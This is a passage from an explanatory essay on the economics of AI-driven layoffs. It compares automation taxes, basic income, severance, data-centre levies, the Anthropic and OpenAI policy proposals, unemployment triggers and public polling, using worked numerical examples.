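The trap depends on how owners spend their money. In the example, a replaced worker loses $60,000 and recovers $18,000, a net loss of $42,000, and the owners gain the same amount. Their combined income therefore doesn't change. Sales fall only because Falk and Tsoukalas assume that workers spend half of their income in the sector and owners spend none.

They relax this assumption in an extension where owners also spend half of their profits in the sector. Firms then automate 61%, and the joint optimum stays at 35%. The remaining gap between the two rates comes entirely from friction, the cost of reorganising, which the model treats as money that nobody receives. In practice, firms pay much of it to engineers and consultants. If these recipients also spent half of it in the sector, the gap would vanish and both rates would be 70%.

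So much depends on whether owners spend as much of an extra dollar as workers do. They probably spend less, since rich households save more of their income and some owners live abroad. But their savings can pay for investment, such as the construction of data centres. Discussing a similar scenario from the firm Citrini Research, in which AI layoffs cause a recession, an economist quoted by Finviz points out that whoever receives the income from higher productivity spends or invests it.

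In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht raises another objection to the Citrini scenario, that it leaves out what happens when services become cheaper. If competition makes the claims office pass its $2 million gain to customers, they have $2 million more to spend on other things. Falk and Tsoukalas include only one sector, so their calculation omits any of this spending that goes to other sectors. They argue that adding more sectors would deepen the trap, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in the others. Lost wages would have that effect, but the savings from lower prices would also spread to the other sectors.

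The joint optimum counts only profits, which also affects what Falk and Tsoukalas find about better AI. Suppose AI does each task 10% better than a person, and customers outside the sector spend ten times one firm's original payroll. Each firm then hopes to take sales from the others, so all of them automate about 78% of tasks, while the joint optimum stays at 35%. But customers get more for their money, and Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates this gain.

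Their benchmark is just as sensitive to how much workers' income counts. Under their formula, a government that valued a dollar of workers' income at more than half a dollar of profit would allow no automation in this example. Few people would accept that as a general rule. It follows because the model assigns almost no value to what displaced workers might go on to produce.

### Central banks, and the numbers in the example

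If spending fell across a whole country, its central bank could cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and investment, but the model has no central bank. American spending doesn't look weak at the end of 2026, when unemployment is low and prices are still rising, and the economist quoted by Finviz thinks the Federal Reserve still has room to cut. Rate cuts work slowly, though, and can't be aimed at one town or industry. They also stop helping once rates are close to zero.

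Falk and Tsoukalas chose the numbers in the example to illustrate the formulas and didn't estimate them from data. Of these numbers, income replacement has the clearest evidence. Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced Pennsylvania workers earned about 25% less in the long run, which suggests a value of 0.75 instead of 0.30. At 0.75, firms automate 68% and the joint optimum is 57.5%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 11. The right tax falls from $18,000 to $6,400 a year. Losses are larger in the first years after a layoff, so a temporary tax could reasonably start higher. Doubling the friction halves both the firms' automation rate and the joint optimum.

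The trap would show up as falling profits during mass layoffs, but American profits have been rising. Falk and Tsoukalas say layoffs have not yet been large enough for their mechanism to be visible.

The assumption that each automated task removes a paid job also looks too strong for now. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks without taking over whole jobs. According to Fortune (2026), the investment firm a16z makes a similar point about the Stanford payroll research, which found that entry-level employment rose where AI assists workers.

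Automation can leave households worse off even when there is no shortage of spending. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, uses a model in which prices and wages adjust freely and households save against the risk of losing income. Consumption falls if AI mostly replaces low-skilled work, makes it harder for those workers to move up, wears out existing equipment faster and enriches only a few owners. It rises if AI makes firms much more productive and more people own a share of the gains. Bayraktar uses American data on AI use, investment, share ownership and spending habits to place the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes.

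Bayraktar calls the bad outcome a stress test, and some of its assumptions are severe. When automation is at about half of its maximum, equipment loses 18.5% of its value a year instead of 6%. Reversing only the assumption about workers moving up to skilled work raises consumption, output and capital substantially, which is a reason to spend part of any tax revenue on training.

### When a temporary payment would be enough

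The trap might also be one that firms could escape together and then stay out of. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region where service firms already use AI and choose whether to keep full teams or let it replace part of them. A firm with a full team does better work and can charge more, but it has to pay its staff even when business is slow. An automated firm pays a supplier outside the region for each job.

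In a numerical example of their model, each firm's team costs $6 million, and AI could replace half of it. Clients outside the region spend $8 million with each firm, and local workers spend half their wages on the firms' services. Each firm therefore sells $11 million if all firms keep their teams and $9.5 million if all automate. A firm that keeps its team pays 10% of its sales in AI fees, and a firm that automates pays 40%.

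| What the firms do | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| All keep their teams | $3.9 million each |
| One automates, the rest keep their teams | $3.6 million for the one |
| All automate | $2.7 million each |
| One rebuilds its team, the rest stay automated | $2.55 million for the one |

No firm gains by being the only one to automate or the only one to rebuild its team, so the region's outcome depends partly on what firms expect the others to do. A region that has automated could recover if automated firms paid a charge that went straight to firms with teams. In this example, an advantage of just over $150,000 a year would persuade a firm to rebuild, ignoring the cost of recruiting and training. The payments would cost the government nothing and would stop once all the teams were back. Banerjee and Wang compare this to California's rules for electric cars, under which carmakers that sell too few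 buy credits from those that sell more.

They also find that local ownership doesn't remove the trap and can make it more likely, because the AI fees leave the region no matter who owns the firms. A central bank can't help much either, because the region has the same interest rate as the rest of the country.

The claims office doesn't fit this case. It saves $3 million in wages and pays $1 million for AI, so automating is profitable whether or not other firms do it. For the temporary payment to work, the extra AI fees would have to exceed the $3 million saving when business is good, as in the example, where they are $3.3 million. A government could test this by asking whether firms would still want to automate if their sales recovered. If so, the payment would have to continue indefinitely, like Falk and Tsoukalas's tax.

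### Other reasons to tax automation

The general case against taxing the things firms use in production still applies, but economists have found several exceptions that don't depend on lost spending.

The simplest exception is a tax system that already favours machines. In a 2020 paper, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the American tax code taxed labour at more than 25%, and equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. They estimated that moving to the rates they consider best would raise employment by about 4% and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. Most of the change would come from taxing labour less and capital more.

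Rajan makes the same argument about AI. An American employer pays social security contributions for every worker but not for an AI system. At 7.65%, the employer's payroll tax on a $60,000 job is $4,590 a year. Adding this tax to the saving in Falk and Tsoukalas's formula raises automation from 65% to about 73%. Rajan would correct this bias with a token tax that starts low and rises gradually. He also suggests a tax credit for training. A firm could use a third of the credit each year that the worker stays employed, even at another company. South Korea's so-called robot tax was a change to the tax credit for investing in automation, and Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that it may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

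*Inefficient Automation* (Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, 2025) finds that a government should slow automation when displaced workers have trouble borrowing, even if it doesn't care about inequality. Suppose a dismissed claims worker needs $20,000 to get through a year of retraining. The interest on a credit card at 25% would be $5,000 a year, while the office could borrow the same sum at 6% for $1,200. The office ignores the worker's higher borrowing cost when it decides how fast to automate. The working-paper version puts the welfare gain from slowing automation at about 4%. A basic income, severance or wage insurance would give displaced workers money to live on, which would reduce the need for a tax on automation.

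João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles favour a temporary tax on robots. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), they assume that workers in routine jobs can't switch occupations, but that young people can choose their training with robots in mind. The best tax is then about 5% in the first decade, 2% in the second and under 1% in the third, and it falls to zero when the last of these routine workers retire. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculate the best tax from evidence on how robots have affected wages at different income levels. They get between 1% and 3.7%, and find that the rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

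These taxes differ greatly in size. The table applies them to the $18,000 a year that AI costs for each replaced job.

| Reason for the tax | Yearly tax per replaced job |
|---|---|
| Lost spending, with 30% of pay recovered | $18,000 |
| Lost spending, with 75% of pay recovered | $6,400 |
| Matching the employer's payroll tax | $4,590 |
| Routine workers who can't switch occupations | About $900, falling to $100 by the third decade |
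| Effects on wage inequality | $180 to $670 |

The last two estimates come from research on industrial robots, and AI may reach more occupations and spread faster. If the same percentages applied to AI, they would lower automation in Falk and Tsoukalas's formula by no more than about 1.5 points. Guerreiro et al. and Costinot and Werning assume that the gains are shared mainly through income tax. Only the argument about lost spending supports a tax as large as the price of the AI, and it depends heavily on how much owners spend and how much pay displaced workers recover.

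## Comparing the three options on the same people and places

Models of layoffs deal with average firms, but every policy pays some people and not others. Comparing five people shows how much the three options differ.

A claims worker has lost a $60,000 job to AI and lives in a town with no data centre. A graduate applied to claims offices that had stopped hiring, and now earns $30,000 in a shop. A retired homeowner lives beside a data centre and has a pension of $24,000 a year. A nurse earns $90,000 at a short-staffed hospital. A call-centre worker in Manila serves American customers.

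The basic income column below subtracts the flat 20% tax on the person's other income that would fund the payments. The data-centre column uses the 100-megawatt site in a county of 8,000 households and assumes the county shares its surplus equally.

| Person | Basic income of $1,000 a month | Six months' severance | Local data-centre tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims worker, no new job yet | +$12,000 a year | $30,000 once | $0 |
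| Graduate in a shop | +$6,000 a year | $0 | $0 |
| Retired homeowner | +$7,200 a year | $0 | $570 to $5,200 a year |
| Nurse | −$6,000 a year | $0 | $0 |
| Call-centre worker in Manila | $0 | $0 | $0 |

For the claims worker, severance is worth two and a half years of basic income, so it is the better deal unless finding a new job takes a long time. If the worker takes a $45,000 job, the gain from the basic income falls to $3,000 a year, and wage insurance would pay more, at $7,500. The graduate gets nothing from severance and may be worse off if it makes employers more cautious about hiring.

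The homeowner's result depends on the detailed rules. If the basic income counted towards the pension, the payment would add nothing, and the tax, then about 16%, would take $3,900 a year unless lawmakers exempted pensions. The data-centre dividend ranges from $570 to $5,200 because some counties waive the equipment tax. The homeowner would also face a higher power bill and possibly a fall in the value of the house. Brookings reports that supply costs on the grid serving 65 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and that data centres caused nearly two-thirds of the rise. The data centres' share is about $125 per resident, though businesses pay part of it.

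The nurse pays $6,000 a year for insurance against a job loss that looks unlikely. But couples pool their payments, so if the nurse's partner earns $25,000, the household receives $24,000, pays $23,000 and comes out $1,000 ahead.

American rules don't cover workers in Manila, but Philippine law requires an employer that installs labour-saving devices to pay dismissed staff at least a month's wages per year of service. Someone with four years there would get at least four months' pay. The government would struggle to offer more, because when an American bank replaces a Manila call centre with American AI, nobody buys the AI in the Philippines and there is no sale, licence fee or data centre to tax. Britain is better off because it can at least tax the AI it buys.

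### The difference in scale

A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost $3.24 trillion a year, or about $8.9 billion a day. The table compares this cost with national data-centre taxes.

| Measure | Yearly yield | Basic income it would fund |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas bill, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion | 5 hours |
| Ending immediate deductions for AI data centres | $3 billion on average | 8 hours |
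| Virginia's electricity tax, applied nationally in 2030 | $4.5 billion | 12 hours |
| 3% tax on receipts | About $9 billion | 1 day |
| Sales tax on servers in every state | $35 billion | 4 days |

The bill in the top row comes from Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat. Her office's estimate, reported by Techstrong.it, implies that data centres use 176 million MWh a year. They could use 405 million MWh a year by 2030, and the tax would then raise about $4 billion.

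*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, estimates that ending immediate deductions would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Revenue would be $6.9 billion in 2027 but would turn negative by 2034, because the change only delays deductions. The $9 billion in the receipts row is 3% of the $302 billion that the industry added directly to the economy in 2024, according to PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026). It is only a rough guide, because receipts are larger than value added, but PwC's definition of the industry also covers IT services that Senator Wyden would exempt.

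If Congress and the states adopted every measure except the Salinas bill, which overlaps with Virginia's tax, they would raise about $52 billion, enough for six days of basic income. PwC, working for the industry's lobby group, estimates that all the taxes connected with data centres came to $204.4 billion in 2024, which would cover 23 days. That total includes the income tax of builders and suppliers, and of the shops where their workers spend money. Many of those people would pay tax in other jobs if data centres didn't exist. A tax on data centres' electricity at Virginia's rate would fund the basic income only if they used 65 times as much power as the entire country does now.

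### What the tax could pay for instead

The $4.5 billion from a national electricity tax would go a long way in smaller programmes.

| Programme | Yearly cost | Who it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and job-search help | $0.7 billion | The claims worker |
| Two years of wage insurance for each of 155,000 displaced people a year | $2.3 billion | The claims worker in a lower-paid job |
| 150,000 trainee posts at $10,000 each | $1.5 billion | The graduate |

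The number of displaced people is the least reliable figure here, because it comes from employers' own announcements. If AI displaced ten times as many people, wage insurance alone would cost $23 billion. The trainee posts would cover about one in 13 of the roughly two million Americans who earn a bachelor's degree each year.

Supporters of data-centre taxes have other plans for the money. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (Office of Rep. Salinas, 2026) would divide it among five federal programmes, with a fifth, about $350 million, going to the Land and Water Conservation Fund, which pays for parks. The campaign group Public Citizen wants an energy tax that falls when operators help to cut household electricity rates. The white paper by Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee lists direct aid to people harmed by AI among the priorities. A sensible division would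 leave property tax to the host county, which has to deal with the noise and the roads, and spend a federal tax on displaced workers wherever they live.

### Mild, severe and unprecedented job loss

In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework with measures for three levels of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. The company has an interest in the debate because it sells AI that can replace workers, would owe some of the taxes under discussion, and was then preparing to sell shares to the public, as Huamani (2026) reports. Huamani's headline, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, overstates the company's position. Anthropic lists levies on AI use among several possible taxes for the worst case, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for it. Its chief economist, Peter McCrory, reported in July that AI had so far had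 no significant effect on the US labour market, according to Fortune (2026).

The table applies the three levels to a labour force of 170 million. The unprecedented range starts at 25%, roughly the unemployment rate in 1933. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026.

| | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 8.5 million | 17 million | 42.5 million |
| Basic income for every adult, a year | $3.24 trillion | $3.24 trillion | $3.24 trillion |
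| $12,000 a year for the unemployed only | $102 billion | $204 billion | $510 billion |
| $30,000 severance for everyone above the 4% level, once | $51 billion | $306 billion | $1.07 trillion |
| National electricity tax of $4.5 billion, per unemployed person | $530 | $265 | $106 |

At 5% unemployment, a universal payment is hard to justify as a response to job loss, since 97 cents of each dollar goes to adults who aren't unemployed. Anthropic suggests wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations and tax credits for firms that move staff into substantially different roles. It cites American evidence that wage insurance pays for itself through lower benefit claims and higher tax receipts, and less encouraging studies from Canada and Germany. It also proposes extending the investment accounts that the federal government now opens for newborns to all working-age adults,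 and letting the accounts hold shares in AI companies. A $1,000 deposit that earns 5% above inflation would be worth only about $2,650 after 20 years, and Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion layoffs in the near term. The change would also bring new shareholders to AI companies, including Anthropic.

At 10%, Anthropic's priority is longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically. It adds monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out and for new entrants who can show a long, unsuccessful search. The graduate working in a shop would still get nothing, because having that job ends eligibility. Severance is weakest here, since struggling firms would owe $306 billion during a slump and bankrupt ones might not pay. The homeowner's dividend could fall to $2,400 if the operator stopped buying servers for two years.

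Anthropic would also support rules at this level to slow the replacement of workers, as long as they apply to every firm. That condition is in Anthropic's interest, because it wouldn't be the only company held back, but it also follows from the layoff model, in which a firm that is alone in slowing its layoffs earns less than its rivals.

At 25% unemployment, severance helps only at the start, because many people would be out of work for years. A basic income would work better, as its gross cost doesn't rise with unemployment. If AI kept national income at its present level, the 20% tax would still cover it, with owners paying a larger share. If national income fell by the amount of the lost wages, the rate would have to rise to about 22.5%. Anthropic proposes a gradual approach, with unemployment benefits lasting longer and converging on the same amount for everyone. For the claims worker,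 that could mean a fall from $3,000 a month towards $1,000.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes a little further than the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Neither tax would raise enough today. Americans realised about $2 trillion of capital gains in 2021, a record at the time, so even a 100% tax on that year's gains would have covered less than two-thirds of the cost. Amodei's argument depends on AI making the economy grow very fast. He also describes public hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic worries, which is plausible, but he gives little attention to the neighbours' specific complaints. He says AI companies should absorb the rise in power prices.

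For the worker in Manila, Amodei proposes that allied countries coordinate economic support, because employment crises can spread across borders, but he doesn't say how much money they should provide. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, which means many governments could not deliver a payment quickly even if someone else funded it.

### OpenAI, the unions and the critics

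OpenAI also has a commercial interest, and its ideas overlap a good deal with Anthropic's. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a tax system that relies more on taxing capital, better pay or shorter hours funded by productivity gains, and cash, training and wage insurance that expand once disruption passes a set threshold. OpenAI calls the ideas early and exploratory.

Its best-known proposal is a public wealth fund. Companies would donate shares to the fund, perhaps 1% to 5% of their stock, according to industry estimates in Fortune (2026). If AI companies were worth $10 trillion, paying out 4% of the fund each year would give each adult between $15 and $74, compared with about $740 under Senator Sanders's proposal for a compulsory 50% stake. Donations could start sooner than compulsory transfers, although the government would probably still need Congress's permission to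 hold the shares.

Unions put more weight on control than on payments. OpenAI would give workers "formal input" into how employers use AI, whereas the American dockworkers' contract bans fully automated equipment. The claims worker could give input and still lose the job. But few workers have the dockworkers' bargaining power, so most could realistically get consultation at best.

Critics distrust the companies' motives, and Fortune (2026) reports that some call OpenAI's paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* makes a more practical objection. OpenAI would limit some of its support to workers in particular industries that AI disrupts, and similar limits in the old programme for people displaced by imports shut many workers out.

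OpenAI is also paying other organisations to develop the ideas. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 grants worth $1 million in total, plus computing credits. One goes to the Tax Foundation for a paper on taxing AI. The foundation already opposed special taxes on data centres before the grant, but readers of the new paper should still know that OpenAI paid for it.

### When the payments should start

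A trigger is a rule that starts or raises payments when a statistic crosses a set level. With a trigger, people don't have to wait for Congress, which has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions of unemployment benefits. Anthropic prefers the unemployment rate as the main trigger because officials publish it every month and people understand it.

But the unemployment rate can fall while jobs disappear. Suppose a town has 950 people in work and 50 looking for it, so unemployment is 5%. If AI removes 50 jobs, the rate rises to 10%. If 60 people then stop looking, 40 of the remaining 940 are unemployed and the rate falls to 4.3%. That is lower than at the start, even though 50 fewer people have jobs. Something similar may have happened in November 2026, when employers cut jobs but unemployment fell.

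Unemployment figures don't measure falling pay either. Once the claims worker takes a $45,000 job, none of the five people counts as unemployed in the United States. The graduate and the nurse have jobs, the homeowner has retired, and the fifth person lives in the Philippines.

Anthropic would therefore also watch participation in the labour force, underemployment, wages and the labour share. The labour share is at a record low, so a trigger based on it would already be paying out, mostly because of changes that came before AI. Officials also publish it only once a quarter and later revise it. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs is probably the best measure to pair with the unemployment rate. It reflects job losses even when people give up looking for work, and retirement hardly affects it. It would not show low pay, so hourly wages would need a separate measure.

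A trigger set at 10% unemployment would also come very late. The economist Claudia Sahm designed one that fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year, for example from 4% to 4.5%. It fired in 2024 without a recession, so a government should link it to cheap measures, such as longer benefits, rather than to a basic income.

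A basic income could also grow in steps, paying $200 a month for each point of unemployment above 5%. It would reach $1,000 a month at 10% unemployment, and each step would cost $648 billion a year. Raising the flat tax by four points at each step would take money out of a weak economy, so the government would have to borrow at first and collect the tax later.

OpenAI's threshold for "AI-driven disruption" would again require somebody to decide what AI caused. The Progressive Policy Institute, another recipient of an OpenAI grant, is designing "livelihood insurance" that would pay when an occupation changes broadly. The claims worker would then need to prove only that they had worked in claims. The graduate would be covered only if the rules included people who trained for the occupation but never got a job in it.

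### Which options fit together

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the year's proposals "a soup, not a plan", but some of them combine well, mainly because they pay out at different times. The table covers two years in which the claims worker finds no new job, with unemployment benefits at 60% of the old wage.

| Months | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Wages during the notice period | $10,000 |
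| 3–8 | Severance | $30,000 |
| 9–14 | Unemployment insurance | $18,000 |
| 15–24 | $1,000 a month | $10,000 |
| Total | | $68,000 |

The total replaces 57% of two years' wages, compared with 20% for the basic income alone. The employer pays for the early months, when it is also making its first savings from AI, and the public pays only for people whose job search lasts longer. A layoff tax that funds trainee posts would also help the graduate.

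Strict job protection works against any plan to fund payments out of AI's profits. If a rule keeps all 50 claims workers in their jobs, there is no gain or rent to tax. Rules that only delay dismissals cost the treasury little.

A basic income that replaces unemployment insurance also makes the claims worker worse off, by $2,000 a month for as long as the benefits would have lasted. A token tax, a receipts tax and an electricity tax would all fall partly on the $300,000 of computing behind the claims office's AI, so together they would add up to more than is apparent when each sponsor presents one alone. States that exempt servers from sales tax while paying firms to keep staff would be subsidising both the computing that can replace workers and the jobs it would replace.

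Some measures that help in a short slump do harm when the change is permanent. Anthropic expects some early tools, such as credits and wage subsidies, to be phased out because they tie income to a job when there may be too few jobs. A law could end them automatically after a fixed number of years unless Congress renewed them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Majorities favour taking money from AI companies, at least when the question doesn't mention the cost. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about a bill to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% when the question credited "a Senator" and 64% when it named Bernie Sanders, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey offered no "not sure" answer, which tends to raise both support and opposition. Even when the question named Sanders, 48% of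 Republicans backed the plan.

Besides the Working Families Power poll on taxing corporations that replace workers, Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey for the political group Project 270, in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on "AI and big tech companies". Neither poll measures support for a tax that would raise the price of people's own insurance.

The broadest test is CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). CSAIP, which campaigns for sharing AI's gains, tested 79 economic policies with the firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read a short argument on each side and then had to choose, and 61 of the policies had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did clearly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. Retraining and compensation for affected workers were among the popular ideas. CSAIP warns that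 popular policies may not match the scale of the problem.

Basic income has polled less well. In an August 2020 Pew survey, 45% favoured and 54% opposed a federal payment of $1,000 a month to all adult citizens, whether or not they work. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed since. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on an AP-NORC poll, describes concern in both parties about AI's effect on jobs and little confidence in either party to manage it.

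Data centres are becoming less popular. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey, 61% opposed "the construction of new data centers in your area" in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. Most respondents were the same people both times. In the summer survey, 58% also expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs over the next ten years, and 12% expected a positive one. People with both worries may want the revenue from taxing data centres and still vote against building them.
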